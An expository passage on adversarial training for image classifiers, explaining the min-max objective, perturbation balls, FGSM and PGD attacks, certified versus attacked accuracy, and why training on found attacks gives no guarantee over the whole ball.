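# Adversarial training on sampled attacks and the missing guarantee over the perturbation ball

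## What adversarial training tries to achieve

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not change the model's answer. At each training step, the algorithm searches for a small change that makes the model do badly, then adjusts the model to do better on the changed input. Most of the theory concerns image classifiers.

### Classifiers and adversarial examples

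An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. It predicts the class with the highest score. The image is represented as a list of numbers, x. In CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so x holds 3,072 numbers, usually rescaled to between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, which are the numbers, often millions of them, that determine how it turns an image into scores.

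The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so a negative margin is an error. It would be natural to train by counting errors, but a tiny adjustment to θ usually changes no answers at all, and so the count gives no hint about which way to adjust. Training uses a surrogate loss instead, a smooth function that stands in for the count. The usual choice is cross-entropy. For an image x with correct label y, and with f_i(x) for the score of class i, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write it as

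$$L(\theta, x, y) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} \exp\big(f_i(x) - f_y(x)\big)\Big).$$

With two classes, the loss depends only on the margin. A margin of 3 gives a loss of about 0.05, a margin of 0 gives 0.69, and a margin of −3 gives 3.05. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over many labelled examples.

A network with a low average error on photographs can still fail on images that are almost identical to them. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and co-workers found that they could change a good network's answer with a perturbation too faint for a person to notice, and they called the perturbed images adversarial examples. *Adversarial Robustness*, a set of conference tutorial slides by Mądry and Kolter, shows a photograph that a classifier labels "pig" with 91% confidence. Adding a certain pattern of noise, multiplied by 0.005, changes the label to "airliner" with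 99% confidence. The pattern looks random, but an attacker has to compute it.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a mostly arithmetic explanation of why such a small change matters. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the n input values, and the attacker moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the sum. The score then rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. This rise grows with n, even though no single value moves by more than ε. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and ε = 8/255, the product εn is about 96. The attack therefore changes the score as much as moving one value of average weight by 96 would, although each value can only range from 0 to 1. Real networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they behave linearly enough to have the same weakness.

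### Which changes count

A guarantee about "small" changes requires a definition of "small". The perturbation set, S, contains every change δ the attacker is allowed to make. S is usually a perturbation ball, which contains every change whose size, in a chosen norm, is at most a radius ε. A norm measures the size of a list of numbers. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

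The ℓ∞ ball is the common choice for images, and on CIFAR-10 the usual radius is 8/255. An image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the attacker may raise or lower each of the 3,072 values independently by up to 8, about 3% of the range. Goodfellow and his co-authors motivated this kind of limit by noting that an 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255, so a sensible classifier should ignore differences below that. A radius of 8/255 is well above that threshold, and the justification for it is the looser idea that people would still see the same picture.

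The norm matters as much as the radius. A change that moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 has size 0.03 in the ℓ∞ norm, about 1.7 in the ℓ2 norm and about 96 in the ℓ1 norm. Even if the attacker changes values only in whole steps of 1/255, each value has 17 possible settings (from −8 to +8), so the ℓ∞ ball contains 17 to the power 3,072 images, a number with 3,780 digits. Values close to 0 or 255 have less room to move, but this only slightly reduces the total.

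Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that ε has an upper limit. An attacker who may change every pixel value by more than half the range can turn any image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can label that grey image correctly for every photograph it came from.

The ball is probably not the right set, and researchers in the field mostly admit this. Mądry and Kolter list rotations and shifts of the image as other changes one might allow, call the choice an important question, and put it aside. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* describes the set people really care about, all the images that look reasonably the same to a human, as extremely hard to characterise. The ball is a mathematically tractable substitute. A proof about the ball covers only the ball, so a classifier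 that makes no errors inside it may still fail on a slightly rotated photograph.

### The min-max objective

Once S is fixed, the goal fits on one line:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

It reads most easily from the inside out. L(θ, x + δ, y) is the loss on the image x after the change δ, judged against the original label y, because a faintly altered pig is still a pig. The "max" picks the allowed change that makes this loss as large as possible. The largest value is the robust loss at x, and the search for it is the inner maximisation. The symbol E takes the average of the robust loss over images and labels drawn from a distribution D, for which a training set stands in. The "min" then picks the parameters that make this average as low as possible, which is the outer minimisation. Aloud: *find the parameters for which the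 worst loss that any allowed change can cause, averaged over images, is smallest.*

The max is inside the min, so the attacker moves second. *From adversarial examples to training robust models* explains that the attacker knows θ in full and fits the perturbation to it. If the order were swapped, the attacker would have to commit to a perturbation before the defender chose the parameters, and would be far easier to beat.

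It also matters that the inner operation is a maximum rather than another average, because training on random noise gives little protection against attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25. A network with no defence misclassified 89.4% of the digits under a simple gradient-based attack. The error was 90.4% after training with uniform random noise from the same ball, and 86.2% after training with ε randomly added or subtracted at each pixel. Training on the attack itself reduced it to 17.9%. Random noise has, on average, no component along any fixed direction, including the one that causes the errors, so it mostly misses what Mądry and Kolter call a "needle in a haystack".

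Worst-case reasoning of this kind is much older than neural networks. Mądry and colleagues trace the formula to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in papers from 1939 and 1945 studied decision rules that minimise the maximum risk. The idea later developed into the field of robust optimisation, where a planner with uncertain data looks for a solution that works for every value of the data in an "uncertainty set". In adversarial training, the perturbation set is the uncertainty set.

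Researchers trained on adversarial examples before anyone wrote out the min-max objective. Szegedy and his co-workers fed adversarial examples back into training, though each one took a slow optimisation to produce. Goodfellow and colleagues produced them quickly with a one-step attack, and remarked that the procedure could be understood as minimising the worst-case error under an adversary. In *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015), Shaham, Yamada and Negahban derived the method from robust optimisation and wrote out the min-max objective. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015) set up a min-max problem of its own. Later papers usually credit the formulation to Mądry and colleagues, which is a little unfair to the 2015 work, but in 2017 they made the objective central, trained against a stronger, multi-step attack, and argued that the problem was solvable in practice.

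### A guarantee, for the exact maximum

Mądry and colleagues claimed that a small value of the objective guarantees that no allowed attack will fool the network, because the loss is then, by definition, small for *all* perturbations in the set.

The cross-entropy formula shows how small a robust loss is enough to guarantee that an image is safe from every change in S. If the loss is below log 2, about 0.69, then the sum inside the logarithm is below 1, so each of its terms is below 1 and every wrong class scores lower than the right one. The average robust loss over a set of images also limits how many can be unsafe. If the average is 0.07, at most about one image in ten can have a robust loss of 0.69 or more, because losses are never negative and a larger share would push the average up. The rest, at least about nine in ten, are safe from any attack that stays inside S, including attacks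 not yet invented.

All of this holds for the exact maximum, which the training algorithm does not compute. Shaham and colleagues already called the exact inner problem intractable in general. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) repeats the more precise result that finding the worst margin in the ball exactly is NP-hard, which means that every known exact method has a running time that can grow extremely fast with the size of the network. So the algorithm runs an attack, a search guided by the gradient of the loss, and lowers the loss at the change δ̂ that the search returns. The maximum in the objective covers so many images that their count has thousands of digits, while the algorithm trains on only one or a few of them.

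Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that they computed only approximate maximisers, and that isolated points with much higher loss might exist somewhere in the ball. In their experiments, gradient-based searches from many starting points kept ending at similar loss values, so better maxima seemed hard to find by such methods. That may well be right, but the guarantee must cover every point in the ball, including any that these searches miss. If the average loss at the attacks found is 0.07, we know only that those particular changes mostly fail.

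### Bounds from below and from above

One inequality relates what an attack delivers to what the objective asks for:

$$L(\theta, x+\hat{\delta}, y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\le\; U(\theta, x, y).$$

The left inequality holds because δ̂ is a member of S, and the maximum over a set is at least the value at any member. The right inequality holds because a program computes the upper bound U from a set that contains every output the network could produce on the ball, so U may exceed the robust loss but never falls below it. Melis and colleagues place adversarial training at the left end of this chain and certified training, which minimises an upper bound, at the right.

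*Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes a danger in minimising a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Where this bound is loose, it understates the loss, so the optimiser can drift towards parameters where damaging changes still exist but the attack misses them. A loose upper bound overstates the loss, which tends to push the optimiser away from parameters where the bound is loose. However, Kaulen and colleagues note that networks trained on upper bounds generally do far worse on ordinary images than conventionally trained ones.

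### Clean, attacked and certified accuracy

The same chain applies to accuracy in reverse order, since high loss goes with low accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the model classifies correctly. True robust accuracy, the quantity of interest, is the share for which the model is correct at every point of the ball. Attacked accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly after a named attack. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network for every input in a region, and certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which it proves that no perturbation in the ball causes an error.

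Take any one test image. If the verifier has proved it safe, it is safe, assuming the verifier is sound. If it is safe, then it survives every attack within the ball, including the one somebody happened to run. So the proved images are all among the truly robust ones, and the truly robust ones are all among the survivors:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{attacked accuracy}.$$

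Suppose there are 100 test images. An attack breaks 40 of them, including any the model misclassified to begin with, since making no change is also an allowed change. Attacked accuracy is therefore 60%. A verifier proves 35 images safe, so certified accuracy is 35%. The remaining 25 survived the attack, but the verifier could not prove them safe, so true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 35% to 60%. A stronger attack might break some of the 25, and a more precise verifier might prove some of them safe, but neither would change the results for the other 75.

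Certified accuracy should never exceed accuracy under attack at the same radius, so if it does, the certificate or the attack has a bug. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) compares the two using AutoAttack, a fixed and widely used set of attacks, and finds that accuracy under attack is higher at every radius.

Either limit can be very loose. Mądry and colleagues noticed that Shaham and colleagues had reported 70% accuracy under a one-step attack at ε = 0.7, a radius at which the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. With ten equally common classes, robust accuracy at that radius cannot exceed 10%, because the classifier gives the grey image a single label, which is correct for at most a tenth of the images. Even without a certificate, we can tell that the reported figure overstated robust accuracy by at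 least 60 percentage points.

The lower bound that certification gives on robust accuracy can also be loose. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training, reports that on MNIST with ε = 0.1, a network trained with an adversarial training method called EDAC kept 98.95% accuracy under attack, while its certified accuracy was almost 0%. Its true robust accuracy could be almost anywhere between those figures, and it may be excellent, since a failed proof does not produce an adversarial example. For a network trained with TAPS, a certified-training method, the two figures were 98.58% and 98.52%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.06 of a percentage point.

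## How an attack is found inside the ball

The inner maximisation starts with one image x, its label y and a network whose parameters stay fixed during the search. Nobody can try every change in the ball, so the search follows the gradient.

Ordinary training computes a slope for each parameter, which is how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. The list of these slopes is the gradient. Backpropagation computes it by working backwards through the network layer by layer, and can continue to the input to compute a slope for each input value. These input slopes form the input gradient, ∇ₓL, which has 3,072 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image. Computing it takes one forward pass, which produces the scores and the loss, and one backward pass, which produces the slopes.

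### A single step

Near x, the loss is close to a linear function of the input. With g_i for the slope at input value i,

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i.$$

Suppose this approximation held across the whole ball. In the ℓ∞ ball the attacker chooses each δ_i independently between −ε and ε, so the sum is largest when δ_i is +ε wherever the slope is positive and −ε wherever it is negative. Only the sign of each slope matters. Goodfellow and colleagues named the resulting attack the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

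$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

This one step caused an undefended linear classifier to misclassify 99.9% of the MNIST digits at ε = 0.25, and an undefended convolutional network to misclassify 87.15% of preprocessed CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.1.

### When one step is exact

For a linear classifier with two classes, the approximation is exact. For example, if the margin is a weighted sum of three input values with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5), then the input x = (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) has margin 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.45. The margin is positive, so the classifier is right. Raising the cross-entropy is equivalent to lowering this margin.

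Moving the first value down by ε costs 2ε of margin, moving the second up costs ε, and moving the third down costs 0.5ε. The worst change therefore costs 3.5ε, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. At ε = 0.1 the input becomes (0.2, 0.3, 0) and the margin falls to 0.10, still correct. At ε = 0.15 the margin is −0.075, an error. (The third value is then −0.05. If inputs may not go below 0, it stops there and the margin is −0.05, which is still an error.)

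The formula gives a threshold radius of 0.45/3.5, about 0.129. No change within a smaller ball causes an error, but some change within a larger one does, at least where the inputs have room to move. FGSM returns the true maximiser here, so the loss at the attack equals the robust loss and the guarantee holds. Goodfellow and colleagues showed the same thing on real data with a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25, and no other attack in that ball can do more harm. Liao, Zachariah and Perez-Lebel point out in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* that training a linear model against such attacks is a convex problem, so it has no inferior local optima, and they give fast solvers for it.

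"Sampling" is a slightly misleading word for the attacks in adversarial training, because only the starting point is random and the gradient guides the search from there. If the attacker in the example at ε = 0.15 drew changes uniformly at random from the ball instead of using the slopes, only one draw in 384 would produce an error, even with just three input values. With 3,072 values and weights of equal size, a random draw typically shifts the weighted sum by about 1/96 as much as the signed step does, because most of the small movements cancel.

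### What a hidden layer changes

A neural network has hidden layers between its input and its scores. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum and commonly passes it through a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit whose sum is negative at x contributes nothing to the scores or the gradient at x.

One such unit is enough to defeat FGSM. Let there be a single input value and a radius of ε = 1, and let the margin after a change δ be

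$$m(\delta) = 0.5 - 0.2\,\delta - 2\max(0,\,-\delta-0.4).$$

At δ = 0 the last term is zero and the margin falls slowly as δ increases, so FGSM moves to δ = 1, where the margin is 0.3 and the answer is still correct. At δ = −1 the margin is −0.5 and the answer is wrong. The gradient at x is the correct slope for the linear piece containing x, but the successful attack lies on another piece, where the hidden unit is active. A ReLU network has many such pieces, one for each pattern of active and inactive units that can occur. Searching within a piece is as easy as in the linear case, but finding the right piece is hard.

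### Projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, does this, and Mądry and colleagues made it the standard attack for training:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here x^t is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which returns any point outside the ball to the nearest point inside it. ("Descent" is a leftover from optimisation, where the usual aim is to minimise. The attack climbs the loss, which amounts to descending its negative.)

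A run begins at a random point, which the attack chooses by adding a separate random number between −ε and ε to each input value. The attack computes the input gradient at that point, moves each value by α in the direction of the sign of its gradient component, and projects the result onto the ball. For the ℓ∞ ball, projection means clipping each value to within ε of the original. A second clip keeps the value in the valid pixel range. The attack repeats the gradient step and clipping a fixed number of times and returns the last point. An attacker with enough computing time can restart the run from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

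For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and ε = 8, on the 0–255 scale. The attack may move a colour value of 100 anywhere between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and its slope is positive for three steps, it goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. By then the other 3,071 values have moved too, so the slope may have turned negative, and the next step would take the value to 106. Seven steps can move a value by up to 14, which is enough to reach either limit from 100 but not to get from 92 to 108. For MNIST, they used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1.

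The formula discards the size of the slopes, as FGSM does. Mądry and colleagues did this to make the step size easier to choose, since every value with a non-zero slope moves by exactly α, however steep the loss is. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) describes the signed step as an ordinary gradient step whose length depends on the current gradient. Scaling the step by the accumulated past gradients instead of the current one turns the attack into the optimiser AdaGrad.

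The projection is simple only for some shapes of ball. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that for most other measures of perturbation size, the projection has no formula, so existing versions of PGD do not apply. It also reports that the quality of PGD's solutions depends on the step sizes and the number of steps.

The random start gives the search a chance to reach pieces of the function that the gradient at x does not reveal. In the one-value example, small steps from a start below −0.4 move left to the error, while those from a start above it move right, away from the error. A single run therefore succeeds with probability 0.3, and ten runs all fail with probability 0.7¹⁰, about 3%. The random start also matters for training. *From adversarial examples to training robust models* warns that if every search begins at the original image, training can produce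 a loss that is shallow at that image and steep nearby.

During training, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD only once each time an image came up. They saw no benefit in restarts, since the image would get a new random start on the next pass. Testing has no later passes, so people often do use restarts there. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, attacked small networks for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, with 20 steps of size ε/4 from three random starts, and kept the worst result for each image. The loss levelled off before the twentieth step. But the average loss curves looked much alike for adversarially trained networks that differed substantially in accuracy under attack, so a flat curve indicates little more than that the search has stopped improving.

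More searching finds more errors. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Mądry and colleagues measured 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. On their MNIST network, accuracy under 40-step PGD was 93.2% with one start and 90.4% with twenty. More searching also takes more computation, because each step requires one forward and one backward pass. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) reports that, for a small MNIST network, each pass over the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training and 8.5 seconds with seven PGD steps.

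### A hundred thousand starts

Earlier work had used a single linear step, but Mądry and colleagues tested experimentally how close PGD comes to the true maximum of the loss. For five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, they ran PGD from 100,000 uniformly random points in the ball around each image, continuing until the loss stopped rising. They did this for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

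The runs ended at many different places. The end points were about as far apart as two random points in the ball would typically be, and their directions from the original image were nearly at right angles. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle, which confirms that they were separate peaks, though it stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some of the harmful changes pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, so a single step along that gradient would have moved away from them.

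Yet the peaks were almost the same height. For each image, the 100,000 final losses formed a narrow cluster with no outliers, and they were much lower for the adversarially trained networks. Mądry and colleagues compared this with the common belief that, in ordinary training, a network's loss has many local minima of similar value and it hardly matters which one training finds.

From this they conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only the gradients of the loss with respect to the input, will find significantly higher peaks in the loss than PGD does. PGD would then be a "universal" first-order adversary, and a network that withstands it would withstand every other first-order attack. They considered the restriction to first-order attacks reasonable because nearly all of machine learning relies on first-order methods, and they likened it to cryptography, which usually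 promises security only against attackers with limited computing power.

Isolated, much higher maxima may still exist, as the paper notes, and a rough calculation shows how easily the experiment could miss them. A peak's basin is the set of starting points from which PGD climbs to that peak. If the basins of all the much higher peaks together fill one millionth of the ball, 100,000 random starts will miss them about nine times in ten. A millionth is not especially small here, since even a cube half as wide as the ball in every direction fills only 1/2^3,072 of it. For the ten images, the experiment is therefore good evidence that any higher peaks have small basins, but it gives no limit on how high those peaks are.

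Exact search showed that PGD misses errors. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) gave each undecided ReLU a variable set to 0 for inactive or 1 for active, and used a solver to search the combinations. Across the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks they tested, the solver found more adversarial examples than a strong first-order attack.

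The error rate an attack finds can be close to the true rate. For one MNIST network at ε = 0.1, *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation* reports a 2.11% error rate under 200 steps of PGD with ten restarts, while an exact solver bounded the true rate at 2.23%, so PGD missed successful attacks on at most 12 of the 10,000 digits. That network was trained with a method that makes networks easy to verify, though, so PGD may miss more on other networks.

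An exact solver is not a first-order attack, so none of this contradicts the conjecture. Attacks that use the same gradients in other ways test it more directly. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) compares APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with an attack that chooses its directions by the conjugate gradient method. APGD tended to keep moving towards the same local optimum, while the conjugate-gradient attack searched more widely. The conjugate-gradient attack did almost equally well with five restarts of 100 steps and with one run of 500, which suggests that the variety came mostly from its search directions rather than from the random starts.

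### High loss without an error

The conjecture is about the height of the loss, and an attacker wants a wrong answer. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, showed that these can come apart. Cross-entropy equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class. Take ten classes and two outputs that the attacker could bring about:

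- The true class gets 0.11 and every other class 0.10 or less. The loss is 2.21, and the answer is correct.
- The true class gets 0.49 and one other class 0.51. The loss is 0.71, and the answer is wrong.

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy can prefer a perturbation that leaves the model's answer correct over one that causes an error, because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct class. Suppose one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and two wrong classes 0.30 each, while another gives the correct class 0.45 and a single wrong class 0.55. The first has the higher loss, but only the second causes an error. A perfect optimiser would not help, since it would only choose the first more reliably.

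The size of the problem depends on the number of classes, K. A loss below log 2, about 0.69, guarantees a correct answer, and a loss above log K guarantees a wrong one. With two classes, these limits are equal and there is no conflict. With ten classes, log K is 2.30, and an answer with a loss between 0.69 and 2.30 can be right or wrong. With a thousand classes, the upper limit is 6.9.

The change that maximises the loss can fail to cause an error even in a linear classifier, once there are three classes. Robey and colleagues give an example with two inputs and the scores (−x₂, −x₁, x₁). At x = (0, −1) the scores are (1, 0, 0), and the first class is correct. The attacker may move x by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. The change that maximises cross-entropy is (0, 0.8), which lowers the correct score to 0.2 and leaves the others at 0. The loss is 0.97, but the classifier still chooses the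 correct class. Moving diagonally by (0.57, 0.57) gives scores of about (0.43, −0.57, 0.57). The loss is slightly lower, at 0.92, but the third class now has the highest score. The diagonal change causes an error because it raises the third score while lowering the first, whereas the loss-maximising change reduces the correct class's lead over both other classes without eliminating it.

The attack that Robey and colleagues propose, BETA (for "best targeted attack"), builds this concentration in. For each wrong class j it runs a separate search for

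$$\delta_j \in \arg\max_{\delta \in S}\; \big[f_j(x+\delta) - f_y(x+\delta)\big],$$

and then keeps the δ_j with the largest value. A positive value means that class j outscores the correct class and the attack has succeeded. They prove a converse too: if the true maximum over all wrong classes and all changes is zero or less, the ball contains no adversarial example. Unlike the count of errors, the difference between two scores has a useful gradient, so the attacker can pursue errors directly without a surrogate loss. The defender still needs one, and Robey and colleagues keep cross-entropy for that side. Attacker and defender then optimise different quantities, hence the "non-zero-sum game" of the title.

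The proof needs exact maxima, but BETA, like PGD, takes gradient steps on a function with many local maxima and can miss the highest one. BETA corrects what the search maximizes but doesn't make the maximum easier to find. It also needs K − 1 searches per image, where K is the number of classes, so nine for CIFAR-10.

The corrected objective finds more errors. A CIFAR-10 network trained on ten-step PGD kept 46.74% accuracy under that attack and 43.64% under ten-step BETA. On nine strong networks from a public leaderboard, 30 steps of BETA gave accuracies within 0.17 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, the standard test suite, in about a fifth of the time. But an existing targeted version of APGD, which also targets wrong classes one at a time, was as strong as BETA or very slightly stronger on all nine. The benefit seems to come from targeting single classes, whichever optimiser is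 used.

### Changing only the loss

Running nine searches instead of one could strengthen an attack whatever loss they maximise. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) helps to separate the effect of the loss from that of the number of searches. It compares single searches of 100 steps that differ only in the loss. One search used cross-entropy. Another used the margin, with its sign reversed, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not change this ratio, so a network cannot weaken the attack merely by producing larger scores.

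They also tried a hybrid that starts the search with cross-entropy and then switches to the ratio. A refined version first takes a few steps that push the image away from the class the network ranks tenth. The table gives the accuracy under attack, in percent, of four networks of the same type at ε = 8/255. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Images | Classes | Cross-entropy | Ratio | Refined hybrid | Targeted APGD |
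|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 70.28 | 68.23 | 67.44 | 67.29 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 68.27 | 66.21 | 64.72 | 64.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 44.06 | 39.59 | 38.94 | 38.81 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 37.43 | 32.52 | 31.40 | 31.28 |

On CIFAR-10 the first three attacks each took about 275 seconds and the targeted one took 1,938. For the same computing time, replacing cross-entropy with the ratio broke about two more images in every hundred, and between four and five more on the sets with 100 and 200 classes. The difference is in the direction Robey and colleagues' argument predicts, though four networks is a small sample. The hybrid closed most of the remaining gap to the targeted attack. Reversing its order, so that the ratio came first, gave a weaker attack. Al-Najjar and Jelasity's explanation is that cross-entropy supplies strong gradients at the start and the ratio works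 better at the end.

These results cast doubt on the conjecture about first-order attacks. All the attacks in the table use only gradients, but changing the function they differentiate changed accuracy under attack by up to six points. PGD on cross-entropy may well be close to the best attack for raising cross-entropy, but that does not make it the strongest first-order attack for causing misclassification.

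### Cheaper searches for training

An evaluator attacks each test image once, while training repeats the attack on every image in each pass through the data. Much recent work therefore aims to reduce the compute needed for the search, even if that makes the attack somewhat weaker.

One approach is to avoid repeating computation. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes two older methods that do this. FreeAT uses the same backward pass for the attack and the parameter update, and YOPO avoids most full backward passes by using an approximation based on the first layer. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) found that successive steps of an attack repeat much of each other's computation, so more of it could be avoided.

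In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) removed the backward pass. They fitted a linear regression that predicts the input gradient from the values of all the hidden units, which the forward pass already computes, and used the predicted gradient in the attack instead of the true one. This increased throughput by 532% over FGSM while keeping much of FGSM's strength.

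Others keep the true gradient and take only one step. Training on plain FGSM can go badly wrong, with the network abruptly losing its resistance to PGD, and a step of fixed length seems to be part of the cause. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, therefore adapt the length to how curved the loss is. Let g be the input gradient at the random start and g′ the gradient after the step. They compute

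$$r = \frac{\sum_i \operatorname{sign}(g_i)\, g'_i}{\sum_i |g_i|}, \qquad \alpha^* = \min\Big(\alpha_{\max},\, \frac{\alpha_0}{1-r}\Big) \text{ for } r < 1,$$

and use the maximum length when r is 1 or more. If the loss is linear along the step, the gradient does not change and r is 1. If the slopes have flattened or reversed by the end of the step, r is smaller, which is a sign that the step may have passed over a peak, and the next one should be shorter. With their settings at ε = 8/255, the maximum length is 16/255. The rule chooses it whenever r exceeds about 0.68, and it cuts the step to about 5/255 when r is 0.

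The parameter update already requires a backward pass at the perturbed image, so computing g′ adds almost no work. But g′ comes too late to use on the current images, so SORA applies a running average of r to the next batch, assuming that neither the network nor the data changes much in between. The rule set the length to its maximum almost throughout on CIFAR-10, but kept adjusting it on PathMNIST, a set of medical images.

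SORA also draws a separate random step for each input value, between 0 and α*, and clips the result only to the valid pixel range. A value can therefore end up as far as 3ε from the original. This may help training, since accuracy under PGD fell when Teymourian and colleagues clamped the step. But the loss at a point outside the ball is no longer a lower bound on the robust loss inside it.

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, accept a cheap search and change what the network learns from its result. Given the change δ̂ that a single-step attack returns, they replace the cross-entropy at x + δ̂ with a quadratic function of the change in the scores:

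$$L(f(x)) + d^{\top}\nabla_f L(f(x)) + \tfrac{1}{4}\lVert d\rVert_2^2, \qquad d = f(x+\hat\delta) - f(x).$$

This bound is never lower than the loss it replaces, and minimising it penalises any large movement of the scores, even one that has not yet caused an error. You and Lee found that it improved the robustness of several fast training methods. Despite its name, the bound applies only at the change the attack found, so the loss elsewhere in the ball can still exceed it.

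## How the model is updated on the attacks found

The outer minimisation adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs that the attack found. In code, this looks like ordinary training on altered data.

### The training loop

Training splits the images into small batches and updates the parameters once per batch. The lecture slides *Mathematics of Data* (Cevher, 2023) give the procedure in roughly this form, with k-step PGD as the attack.

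```
choose initial parameters θ at random
for each pass through the training set:
    for each batch of K labelled images:
        total ← 0
        for each image x with label y in the batch:
            δ ← random point in the ball
            repeat k times:
                g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to the input
                δ ← project(δ + α · sign(g))
            total ← total + gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ
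        θ ← θ − (learning rate / K) · total
```

With k attack steps and one update, each batch requires k + 1 pairs of forward and backward passes, where ordinary training requires one. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten attack steps, batches of 128 and 100 epochs. On the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this takes about 39,100 updates and 430,000 pairs of passes. The attack steps have to run one after another because each starts where the last one ended.

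### Why the perturbation stays fixed

The last gradient in the loop treats δ as a constant, although the attack computed δ from θ. Ignoring this dependence makes no difference if the attack is exact.

Take the linear classifier from the previous section, with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5), input x = (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and ε = 0.1. Its worst margin in the ball is

$$\sum_i w_i x_i - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

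Differentiating this with respect to the weights accounts for how the attack changes with them, and gives (0.2, 0.3, 0). If we hold δ fixed, the margin is a weighted sum of the attacked input values, so its gradient is the attacked input, which is also (0.2, 0.3, 0). The two gradients agree because δ already maximizes the loss over the ball. A slight change in the weights may shift the maximizing δ slightly, but that shift has no first-order effect on the loss.

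John Danskin proved the general result in the 1960s, in work on max-min problems and the allocation of weapons. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) on one image, and φ(θ) for its maximum over S, the robust loss. The theorem has three conditions:

- S is compact, which for a ball means closed and bounded.
- For every δ in S, g is differentiable in θ.
- The gradient ∇_θ g is continuous in θ and δ together.

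Then φ has a slope in every direction h, and

$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} h^{\top} \nabla_\theta g(\theta, \delta),$$

where S*(θ) is the set of *all* the changes that attain the maximum. If there is only one, δ*, then φ is differentiable at θ and its gradient is ∇_θ g(θ, δ*), which is what the loop computes.

Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger corollary that at any maximiser, unique or not, the negative gradient is a descent direction for the robust loss as long as it is non-zero. They admitted that their networks violated the theorem's conditions in two ways.

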